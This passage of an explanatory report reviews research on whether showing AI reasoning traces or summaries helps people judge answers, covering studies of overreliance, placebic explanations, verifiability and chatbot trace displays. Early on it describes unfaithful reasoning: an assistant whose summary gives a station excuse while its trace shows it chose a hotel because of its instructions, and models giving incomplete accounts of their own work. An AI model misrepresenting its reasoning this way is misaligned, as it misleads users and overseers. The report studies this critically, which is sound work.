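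Traces will probably become less informative even if nobody uses recurrent depth again, because developers routinely lower perplexity as they improve their models. This should happen first with everyday questions, which are the easiest for a model to answer without writing out its reasoning.

### What a summary can leave out

A summary can misrepresent the trace, just as the trace can misrepresent the computation. Suppose the travel assistant's trace reads: "Both hotels fit. Instructions favour the Harbour. Mention the station." A summariser might turn this into "Compared two hotels and chose the one closer to the station." The user would then see only the excuse about the station, although the trace showed that the assistant chose the Harbour because of its instructions.

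The two gaps compound. If traces mention a hint 25% of the time, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did, and a summariser keeps 60% of those mentions (an invented figure), the user learns about the hint in only 15% of cases. Even a perfect summariser could only raise this to 25%, because it can't report what the trace leaves out. A summary can also easily omit the hint, since the trace may mention it only once, in passing.

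*Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) compared summaries of Claude's reasoning with the full traces. The traces were about five times as long, which is not a fault in itself, since summaries are supposed to be short and traces contain a lot of repetition. But one summary of a mathematical solution described only the format of the answer and left out the mathematics. That is a failure, because a user couldn't have told from the summary that the model had done any mathematics.

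Even when a reasoning model summarises its own work, the summary can leave out most of what it tried. *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers* (2025) describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing the 24 game, which involves combining four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. The model tried many combinations, but when the researchers asked it to summarise all its attempts, its summary included only a small subset. The paper suggests this happens because training rewards the final result rather than an accurate account of the search, and because the most recent text has too much influence on what the model writes. A user who asks a chatbot "How did you get that?" may get a similarly incomplete account.

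The answer can also differ from what the trace supports. The same paper gives the example of a model that correctly works out that x = 5 and then concludes that x = 7. A user who saw the full trace could catch this mistake. A summariser might repeat the contradiction, or hide it by writing a derivation that fits the answer.

Errors in summaries are easier to measure than errors in traces. A vendor has both the summary and the trace, so it can have people compare a sample of pairs and count the dropped influences, invented steps and altered conclusions. Nobody has a readable record of what happened inside the model to compare with the trace.

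## What did studies of earlier AI explanations find about trust?

Studies of earlier AI systems mostly found that explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Explanations improved decisions less often, mainly when they made the answer much easier to check. These studies appeared between 2019 and 2025 and used image and text classifiers, simulated assistants and early chatbots, none of which wrote reasoning traces.

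### Measuring reliance

An AI's answer is either right or wrong, and the user either accepts or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| AI is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

Suppose a user answers 100 yes-or-no questions with help from an AI that gets 80 of them right. The numbers below are invented.

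| | AI's answer alone | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 60 | 68 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 8 | 16 |
| All answers accepted | 68 | 84 |
| Correct decisions | 72 | 72 |

The explanation raises agreement from 68 to 84, and the user would probably report more trust in the AI. But the user gains eight correct decisions and loses eight others. Whether such an explanation helps on balance depends on how often the AI is right:

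change in correct decisions = p × (rise in acceptance of right answers) − (1 − p) × (rise in acceptance of wrong answers)

If an explanation makes users 10 percentage points more likely to accept an AI's correct answers and 40 points more likely to accept its wrong ones, their share of correct decisions rises by 5 points when the AI is 90% accurate and falls by 10 points when it is 60% accurate. So an explanation that merely persuades people will look helpful if the AI is accurate enough, although users would do even better by accepting every answer.

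In many early studies that reported success, people did better with an AI's help and explanations than alone, but the AI alone did better still. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists several, including a study on spotting fake hotel reviews. People scored 51.1% alone and 74.6% with an AI that gave explanations, but the AI alone scored 87.0%. A stricter test is complementary performance, where the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

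Judging reliance by outcomes can be unfair to users. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and follows an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Following the AI is plainly sensible, yet the two-by-two table counts it as overreliance in the rare cases when the AI is wrong. Fok and Weld would rather ask whether the user relied on whichever was more likely to be right. That is a better standard for judging a person, but it is harder to measure, and most experiments count outcomes.

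Some researchers instead ask people to predict the AI's decision from its explanation. Buçinca, Lin, Gajos and Glassman found in 2020 that results on such substitute tasks did not predict results on actual decisions.

### More agreement, right or wrong

Bansal and colleagues chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that each had a chance to catch the other's mistakes. They had 1,626 people judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answer logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation usually highlighted words that had influenced the AI. For the LSAT, one of the researchers wrote the explanations, condensing those in a preparation book to two sentences at most and inventing similar arguments for the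 wrong options.

On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People scored 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw highlights. No type of explanation did significantly better than the confidence figure alone on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects largely cancelled out.

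For the book reviews, however, highlights improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could get those reviews right without help, and the researchers suggest that seeing the AI make obvious mistakes taught participants to be wary.

The researchers also showed evidence for the second most likely answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed less often with the doubtful recommendations, but they still had to find the right answer themselves, and they did not make significantly more correct decisions.

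### Explanations with little content

An explanation may raise trust simply by being there. In a psychology experiment by Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked people using a library photocopier if they could go ahead of them. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% agreed if given no reason, and 94% agreed if told the researcher was in a rush. 93% agreed when the researcher said "because I have to make copies", which doesn't explain why the researcher should go first.

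In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect in a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for a mother who disliked salad. Ten saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones. One empty explanation was that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". People trusted the app about as much with empty explanations as with real ones, and generally more than with none. When the app recommended salad for lunch, nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four out of ten people did in each of the other groups.

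With only ten people in a group, this is weak evidence. The empty explanation for the salad also included a promise that the recommended meal would give the best result. That promise, rather than the presence of an explanation, may have persuaded people.

People do notice an explanation's content if they can judge it at a glance. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (2019), Nourani, Kabir and colleagues showed people 40 pictures that a simulated system had labelled as cats or dogs. Some participants saw highlights on the animal's eyes and ears, and others saw them on the background or a patch of fur. The second group significantly underestimated the system's accuracy, although the researchers had fixed how many mistakes each group would see. It was sensible to react to the odd explanations, but these participants would have judged the system's accuracy better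 by ignoring the highlights and counting its mistakes.

### Making people think first

Another approach is to change when people see the AI's answer. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a photographed meal and to choose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to click to see them, make their own choice first, or wait 30 seconds. The researchers call the last three designs cognitive forcing because they push people to think before following advice.

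| When the AI picked the wrong ingredient | No AI | Explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person followed the AI | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |
| Person picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing helped people resist bad advice, but they still did much worse than people who had no advice. It also did not improve results across all the meals, where people found the best complete swap 33% of the time with forcing, 35% with AI but no forcing, and 17% with no AI. Forcing had also made people less likely to follow the AI when it was right, according to a later paper, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues.

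People found the forcing designs more complex, which is another drawback for a commercial product. Those who trusted the AI more also tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that chose its interface by user ratings might therefore pick the one that leads to the most overreliance.

The benefit was also uneven. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking found the best complete swap 11% of the time with forcing, up from 2% without it. For everyone else, the rate rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. Because no group saw the AI's suggestion without an explanation, the experiment cannot show whether the explanations caused any of the overreliance.

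### Making the answer cheap to check

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits, one of them correct. A simulated AI named the correct exit 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

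On small and medium mazes, highlighting the route made no clear difference to how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers. On the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. Following a line through a maze that size is much quicker than searching for the way out. But when the researchers wrote the same route as a list of moves ("left, up, right"), people accepted wrong answers about as often as with no explanation. In a small follow-up, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer.

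People also accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. Since the AI was wrong about one time in five, catching every mistake was worth about 10 cents a maze at the higher rate and a fifth of a cent at the lower. If the AI had been wrong only one time in fifty, catching every mistake would have been worth one cent a maze even at the higher rate. Users of a very accurate model therefore have less reason to check any single answer, and will probably miss a larger share of its mistakes.

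Fok and Weld argue more generally that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets a person verify the answer. For example, a passage in a trusted encyclopedia lets a person verify that Einstein was born in Ulm. But a highlighted sentence of praise is not enough to verify that a film review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible. Explanations help most with problems that are hard to solve but easy to check, such as mazes or finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462.

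In Fok and Weld's view, faithfulness matters little for a single decision, since even a faithful list of a large model's numerical weights would not help anybody check the answer. They limit the argument to decisions made with AI advice, and accept that faithful explanations may be useful for audits or for finding faults in a system.

Fok and Weld support the claim with a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In all five cases where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people and AI together beat either alone. In 21 of the other cases, the combination did not beat both. In the remaining three it did, but people did as well with only the AI's answer and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the studies themselves, after the results were published. They placed written arguments for multiple-choice answers in both groups, so it is not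 obvious in advance which ones allow verification. The maze experiments are stronger evidence because the researchers varied how much effort checking took.

### Chatbot answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested the kind of explanations that chatbots add to their answers. In August 2024, 308 people each answered eight difficult two-choice questions with help from a fictional chatbot called Theta, which was right on half of them. Its answers came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. The last two columns below are calculated from the agreement rates.

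| What people saw | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Correct decisions | Correct decisions if Theta were right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers, as in the older studies. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. Sources alone gave the best results when Theta was right half the time, but explanations and sources together would do better with a more accurate chatbot. The last column depends on people behaving the same way with a more accurate chatbot,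 which they might not.

The sources probably helped because they let people check Theta's answers, but that cannot be the whole reason, since 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who didn't open one and 19.5% for people who had no sources. Participants chose whether to click, so those who opened a source may differ in other ways from those who didn't.

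Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share roughly half. People still agreed with these three answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers whose explanations were consistent. The contradictions helped people reject wrong answers, but other differences between the questions may explain some of the gap, since the researchers did not plant the contradictions.

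For *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people how likely it was that a language model's answer was right. They used a score called AUC to measure how well people could tell right answers from wrong ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities scored 0.75 to 0.78, so they contained useful information about the models' reliability that the explanations did not convey.

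Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at judging the answers. Their score for judging was 0.54 with long explanations, typically 64 to 115 words, and 0.57 with a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]", a difference too small to matter. The researchers then used their data to simulate a chatbot that sounds unsure when its internal confidence is low. People's confidence matched the chatbot's accuracy better, but their own answers did not improve, probably because they knew too little about the subjects to find a better answer.

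### How far the results agree

Most of these results make sense if people check an explanation when checking is easy and otherwise treat it as a sign of competence. Checking a two-sentence argument about a logic puzzle takes almost as much work as solving the puzzle, and only 2% of the LSAT participants reported using the explanations to validate the AI's answer. But people can quickly see that a line goes through a wall, or that a patch of background has been marked as evidence of a dog.

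But this account does not predict how much harm an uncheckable explanation will do. The LSAT arguments made people less accurate when the AI was wrong, while the written maze directions, which were also tedious to check, made no difference. The highlights on book reviews helped, even though they could not prove an answer. These results differ partly because Bansal and colleagues compared explanations with an answer plus a confidence figure, while Vasconcelos and colleagues compared them with an answer alone.

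### From short explanations to long traces

The LSAT and chatbot studies are the closest to reasoning traces, because their explanations were prose and most readers were not experts. The time and effort needed for checking should matter even more with a trace. At about 240 words a minute, the 770-word trace in OpenAI's sample record would take more than three minutes to read. Kim and colleagues' participants spent an average of one to one and a half minutes on a whole question. They also had nothing else to do, whereas someone using a chatbot at work usually does.

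People may also take a trace too literally. In a smaller study by Kim and colleagues, 9 of 16 ChatGPT users thought its explanations showed, at least partly, how it had reached its answers, especially when it listed steps or sources. The three who firmly disagreed all knew a lot about language models. A panel labelled as the model's thinking would presumably encourage people to take it literally.

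The effect of length is harder to extend to reasoning traces. Steyvers and colleagues tested explanations much shorter than a typical trace, and a reader who gives up on a trace after two paragraphs may be impressed by its length or annoyed by it. The explanations they tested also supported an answer the model had already chosen. A trace can contain doubts, rejected answers and corrections, which might make readers more cautious or persuade them that the model has already checked its answer.

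Contradictions may be a less useful warning in a trace than in a one-paragraph explanation, because the model may only have corrected itself, as in the example that first settled on 3 and then reached 21. Kim and colleagues also caution that readers may miss contradictions in long or technical text.

Traces also differ in timing, since most of these experiments showed people the answer and its explanation together. A product that displays the trace as the model writes it makes the user wait for the answer, as Buçinca and colleagues did with a 30-second delay. But their participants could form their own view during the delay because they had only the photograph to look at, while someone who is reading the model's reasoning may not.

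## Do people judge answers better when they see the reasoning?

In most experiments so far, seeing a model's reasoning made people trust its answers or agree with them more, but did not reliably help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The main exception is a study of radiologists, who made more accurate diagnoses with step-by-step explanations than with the AI's diagnosis alone. The evidence is stronger for short, tidied-up reasoning than for full traces, because the two main experiments with full traces had conflicting results.

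### Ten logic problems

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people in the United States solve ten LSAT-style logic problems with help from a chatbot. One group saw only the chatbot's answers. Another saw the full reasoning trace first and had to press a button to see the answer. The third saw a short summary of the reasoning, followed by the answer. The researchers chose problems so that the AI got five of the ten right, and did not tell people which answers were wrong.

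| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved (of 10) | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Average overestimate | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

Neither kind of reasoning improved people's scores, though the researchers had predicted before collecting data that both would. The full-trace group solved an average of 0.72 fewer problems than the answer-only group, a statistically significant difference, while the summary group did about as well as the answer-only group. Both groups that saw reasoning trusted the AI more and found the chatbot more interesting to use.

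Everyone overestimated their own score. The full-trace group overestimated most, because they solved fewer problems than the answer-only group but gave almost exactly the same estimate. They did not report a heavier workload either, so they seem to have had no sign that they were doing worse.

Seeing the reasoning also didn't help people tell which of their own answers were right. Steyvers and colleagues used a measure called AUC for ratings of a model's answers, on which guessing scores 0.5. On the same measure, people's confidence in their own answers scored 0.59 with the answer only, 0.56 with the full trace and 0.59 with the summary.

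The full-trace result has a serious weakness because that group used a different model. The other two groups used GPT-5, whose traces are hidden, so the researchers gave the full-trace group gpt-oss-20b. They chose problems on which the two models had the same score, but equal scores don't make the models equally helpful. People could ask unlimited follow-up questions, and GPT-5 may have given better replies. The models may also differ in writing style and in the kinds of mistakes they make.

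The button is another difference between the groups. Fernandes and colleagues argue that it should have helped, because it let people form their own view before they saw the AI's answer, and that a full trace may therefore do more harm than they measured. They may be right, but the button may also have led some people to work from a long trace without looking at the answer. People did worse with a small model, a full trace and a button than with GPT-5's answer alone, but the experiment can't separate how much of that difference came from the trace.

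The comparison between the summary and the answer alone has neither problem, because both groups used GPT-5 and neither had a button. The 95% confidence interval for the summary's effect, based on the published averages and their spread, runs from 0.37 problems worse to 0.23 better. So if summaries helped at all, it was probably by less than a quarter of a problem in ten. They did raise trust by 0.22 points on the five-point scale.

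About 35% of the full-trace group said they had mainly taken the chatbot's answers, compared with 28% of the summary group. In the full-trace group, 21% said they had worked out their own answer and then checked it against the chatbot's, compared with 29% in the summary group. One in ten people in the full-trace group found the trace a burden, and one person asked the chatbot to "dumb it down" and make it shorter.

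All three groups beat the AI's own score of five, so people caught some of its mistakes. But nobody worked without the AI, so the experiment cannot show whether using it helped. The full-trace group scored closest to five, which is what a person who always followed the AI would have scored. This suggests that the group followed the AI more often than the others did, but the scores combine the problems the AI got right with those it got wrong, and only separate counts for each could confirm it.

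### Counting right and wrong answers separately

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) provide such counts in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They had people judge an AI's answers to eight hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance examination for India's leading engineering institutes. Four of the answers were right and four wrong. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an argument about the subject but could rarely solve the problem themselves. They earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

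The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw either DeepSeek R1's full trace, a summary of that trace by another model, a one-sided explanation arguing that the answer was right, or a two-sided explanation giving reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong.

For each group, the paper reports precision, which is the share of accepted answers that were right, and recall, which is the share of right answers that people accepted. Because half the answers were wrong, these two figures also give the share of wrong answers that people accepted:

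share of wrong answers accepted = recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision

For the full trace, this is 0.760 × 0.421 ÷ 0.579, or about 55%.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Full trace | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Summary | 65% | 52% | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

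The paper also reports acceptance rates directly, which differ from the figures above by up to 1.5 percentage points. By these rates, the full-trace group accepted slightly fewer wrong answers than the answer-only group (54.0% against 54.2%).

In a study by Palod and colleagues, showing people a trace raised their acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by 2. These results do not support the paper's conclusion that traces make people accept answers "regardless of their correctness", which would imply similar rises for both. The paper draws the same conclusion about one-sided explanations, where the results fit somewhat better, with rises of 14 points for right answers and 5 for wrong ones.

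The researchers' main measure, false trust, is the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest in the answer-only group, at 47.3%, and lower with every kind of reasoning or explanation, including the full trace (41.9%) and the two-sided explanation (40.9%). Yet the paper says that traces increased false trust compared with the answer alone. It attributes the answer-only group's high figure to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects, but the other groups came from the same population, so this doesn't explain why their figures were lower. The results do support the weaker claim that traces gave people little protection against wrong answers, since those who read the trace still accepted more than half of them.

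The paper calls some of these effects significant but reports no significance tests. Each acceptance rate is based on roughly 100 judgments, so for wrong answers the difference between two groups has a margin of error of about 14 points. The full trace could therefore have reduced acceptance of wrong answers by as much as 12 points or raised it by as much as 16. The two-sided explanation, which looked best, could have reduced it by as much as 20 points or raised it by as much as 7. The trace's 15-point effect on right answers just exceeds its margin of about 13 points, but it could still be due to chance, because it was the largest of eight differences from the answer-only group and the margin treats all judgments as independent even though each person made several.

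A study would need about 230 people in each group, instead of 25, to detect a drop as large as the one seen with two-sided explanations. Until someone runs a study that size, two-sided explanations are a promising idea with little evidence to support it.

Even if the numbers are right, the two-sided explanation would not always be the better choice. It made people less likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Because half the answers were wrong, the extra right answers they rejected were offset by the extra wrong ones they rejected, and they judged the same share correctly as with the full trace. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time and people accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. They would judge 73% of answers correctly with the trace, 66% with the two-sided explanation and 59% with the answer alone. Compared with the trace, the two-sided explanation would lead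 them to reject nine extra right answers for every extra wrong one. That might be worthwhile when a wrong answer could do serious harm, as with the dose of a medicine, but not for a film recommendation.

The effects also varied with how well people knew the problem. Before seeing each answer, people said whether they knew the solution, might find it with more time, or could not solve the problem.

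| Correct judgments | Knew the solution | Might solve it with time | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Full trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who said they knew the solution did best with no reasoning, and much worse with the full trace or the two-sided explanation. Everyone else did better with any kind of reasoning than with none. This pattern is plausible, since an argument could distract people who can already judge the answer and help those who can't, but the first column may rest on very few judgments. The paper does not give the number, but 7 out of 11 would be 63.6%, and 8 out of 13 would be 61.5%.

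When people said the trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and judged 56% of answers correctly. When they said it had not helped, they accepted only 36% and judged 67% correctly. So an unconvincing trace may be a useful warning. But people gave their opinion of the trace after judging the answer, and some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

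People most often felt they understood how the AI had reached its answer after reading a one-sided explanation (83% of cases, compared with 57% for the actual trace). But DeepSeek V3 wrote those explanations, while a different model, R1, had produced the answers.

### What the user knows and the AI does not

Users often have relevant information that the model lacks, such as how a job candidate came across in an interview. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether people still use such information after reading an AI's reasoning. In the study, 752 people played hiring managers and decided on 40 candidates with help from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

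For the first 20 candidates, the person and the AI both had scores from 1 to 5 for education and experience, along with ten past hiring decisions to learn from. For the other 20, the person also had a score for personality fit, and the researchers told people that the AI did not have it. Personality fit mattered most in the formula that set the right decision, where an extra point multiplied the odds of hiring by about 4.5, compared with 3.3 for experience and 2.7 for education.

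People made a first decision alone, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. They earned 7.5 cents each time they were right. While they waited for the recommendation, one group saw only the words "AI is thinking". The others watched a brief or an extensive version of the AI's reasoning appear word by word.

| | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
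| Final decisions that agreed with the AI, person also knew personality fit | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Improvement in accuracy once people knew personality fit | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

All three groups used the extra personality score and agreed with the AI less once they had it. But people who saw reasoning agreed with the AI about four percentage points more often than those who did not, even though they knew it lacked that score. They also improved less. Knowing the score helped the no-reasoning group get 3.6 more of the 20 candidates right, compared with 3.0 more for the extensive-reasoning group.

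The difference of 0.6 candidates is statistically significant but small, and lost knowledge may not explain all of it. Chen and colleagues say that seeing the reasoning modestly improved accuracy with the first 20 candidates, when following the AI was a good idea, so the group that saw it had less room to improve. The four-point difference in agreement is better evidence of crowding out because it does not depend on how people did earlier.

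This experiment also didn't use a real trace, because Gemini's full reasoning was too long. The researchers had a model write a new text instead. For the extensive version, they asked it for three reasons supporting the decision, written "as if you are figuring things out in the moment". For the brief version, they told it to end with a clear decision and not to call the case difficult. In one example, the argument is that a past candidate with much better education and the same experience was turned down, so this one should be too. People read a one-sided argument in the style of a trace, without the doubts a real trace might contain. The experiment therefore applies most directly to polished summaries, which also leave out doubts.

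### Other results in both directions

Two other experiments measured what happened when the AI was wrong, and both found that showing its reasoning did harm. In *AI Knows Best?*, a 2025 study of decisions about tutoring, tutors followed wrong advice 66% of the time when they saw only the AI's label, and 75% when they also saw written reasoning. Among people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, the figures were 76% and 80%. Highlighting the relevant passages had no notable effect.

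In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters had to choose the correct label for each item. When the AI was wrong, seeing its judgment with evidence and reasoning cut their odds of choosing correctly by about 54% compared with having no help. The drop was smaller with the judgment alone, and not statistically significant. The evidence and reasoning were shown together, so either could have persuaded the raters.

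People may not use the reasoning to test the answer. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) showed people reasoning with deliberate errors and found that their trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's verdict. They had the most trouble noticing missing steps, probably because they assumed that the model had left out something obvious. This is a concern for summaries, which have to leave out steps.

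The strongest result in favour of showing reasoning comes from radiology. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes a randomised experiment with 2,020 assessments of patient cases by radiologists. Those who read a step-by-step explanation were 12.2% more accurate than those with no AI, and 7.2% more accurate than those who saw only the AI's diagnosis. Reading a comparison of several possible diagnoses helped much less. The 7.2% advantage is only just statistically significant (p = 0.040), so the result needs repeating. A plausible reason for the advantage is that a radiologist who reads that a scan shows a certain shadow can look for it.

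Someone without that training has to take the explanation on trust. Orson Xu and colleagues tested an AI that explained its judgments of skin conditions to nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, reports that the explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right, but also made them trust it when it was wrong. Clinical training greatly weakened the effect but did not remove it.

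The laypeople, who judged whether photographed moles were cancerous, still did better on average with explanations. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* attributes this largely to deference to the AI. Explanations can thus improve average performance while worsening it in cases where the AI is wrong, and the radiologists' overall gain does not rule out such harm.

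A much smaller study, *LLM4Trust* (2026), also found a benefit. Its 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about how far one party could trust another, with and without a model's step-by-step explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. With so few people, the size of the effect is very uncertain, and these figures too are averages over all the questions.

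### How the evidence fits together

Showing reasoning affects trust most consistently. Both displays of reasoning raised trust in the logic experiment, and both versions raised agreement in the hiring experiment. Palod and colleagues found that people accepted 57.3% of answers shown alone and 64.5% of answers shown with the full trace, but showing a summary hardly changed the acceptance rate compared with the answer alone.

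Summaries had no clear effect on how well people judged answers in the two experiments that used them. Compared with the answer alone, summaries changed the share of correct responses by −0.7 percentage points in the logic experiment and by +2.4 in the science experiment, and neither difference is distinguishable from zero. With full traces, the share was 7 points lower in the logic experiment and 7 points higher in the science experiment. The logic experiment's weaker model may explain the loss, and the science experiment's small sample may explain the gain, so nobody yet knows whether an ordinary reader judges better or worse with a full trace.

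Expertise seems to help when it lets readers check the steps. The radiologists could compare the explanation with the scan, and trained clinicians were harder to mislead about skin conditions. The tutors overrelied less than the Prolific group, but written reasoning raised their overreliance by 9 points, compared with 4 for the Prolific group, so showing reasoning to experts can still increase overreliance. These results fit Fok and Weld's argument about verification, although none of the studies varied how easy the reasoning was to check.

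Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue for a much stronger conclusion, that people should be actively discouraged from asking models for reasons. In their account, text that resembles human thought leads people to see the model as a thinker, and the model's reputation for superior intelligence then leads them to defer to it. They stress that the resemblance alone does not make people defer.

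This could explain why reasoning raises trust even when readers can check little of it. But Lack and colleagues offer no new experiment, and their recommendation would also take explanations away from the radiologists. It would make more sense to discourage people from treating reasoning as proof that an answer is right.

### From a paid session to everyday use

Experiments can require people to look at reasoning that they could usually ignore in a product. Fernandes and colleagues required people to use the chatbot on every problem and deliberately left out the panel that ChatGPT users can open or ignore. Chen and colleagues made people wait until the reasoning had finished. In everyday use, many people would presumably never open the panel, so the benefits and harms of its contents would both be smaller.

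People probably also check sources less at home than in experiments. More than a third of the participants in Kim and colleagues' chatbot experiment opened a source, whereas Lack and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see one of Google's AI summaries click a link to verify it. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is large.

Professionals may not have time to read the reasoning either. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes a trial in which an AI interviewed patients at a primary care clinic before their appointments. The researchers kept its reasoning traces from the physicians, largely because the traces were too long for them to review before seeing the patient. The researchers also found that the confidence the model expressed in its traces was unrelated to whether its diagnosis was right, and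 concluded that traces were unlikely to improve the physicians' diagnoses. They did not test this by showing the traces to anyone.

Some features of everyday use should make people more careful than they were in the experiments. Someone deciding whether to take a medicine has more at stake than 25 cents. They can also search the web, ask a friend, or, in a chat, give the model information it lacks. The hiring managers in Chen and colleagues' study could not tell Gemini about a candidate's personality, and they never learned which of their decisions were right. People who use an AI every day will sometimes discover its mistakes and may learn when to doubt it.

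In both experiments with full traces, the AI was wrong half the time, far more often than people would tolerate in a product. Participants therefore had more reason to check its answers than most users do, and most users may be less careful. None of these experiments followed people for weeks or months, so they cannot show whether regular readers of traces get better at spotting errors or stop looking for them, or whether people gradually lose the ability to solve the problems themselves.

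Many everyday questions have no right answer to score. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had people talk to a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and a situation that had upset them. For some of them, the chatbot displayed a few lines of "thinking" for five seconds before its advice. This thinking was about either offering emotional support or relying on evidence and expertise. The researchers used the same instructions to generate the advice in every group, but people found the chatbot warmer when its thinking was about support, and more competent and trustworthy when it was about expertise. People who saw no thinking found the chatbot less engaging and less interested in them.

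Cox and colleagues found that a few lines about good intentions, with no reasoning that a user could check, were enough to change how people saw the adviser. They measured impressions, so their experiment does not show whether anyone followed bad advice. Those impressions may matter more on personal questions, where users have little else to judge by, than they did in a logic test.

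## Which ways of presenting reasoning help people catch mistakes?

People seem to catch more mistakes when reasoning comes in short steps that they can check one at a time. They often overlook missing steps, and they report fewer errors when the text sounds confident. The formats they like best don't always help them find mistakes. Most of this evidence comes from small studies in which people read tidy explanations of easy problems, only a few steps long. The researchers often asked them outright whether the reasoning contained an error. Of the studies below, only ReTrace used actual reasoning traces.

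### Plans, sub-problems and plain steps

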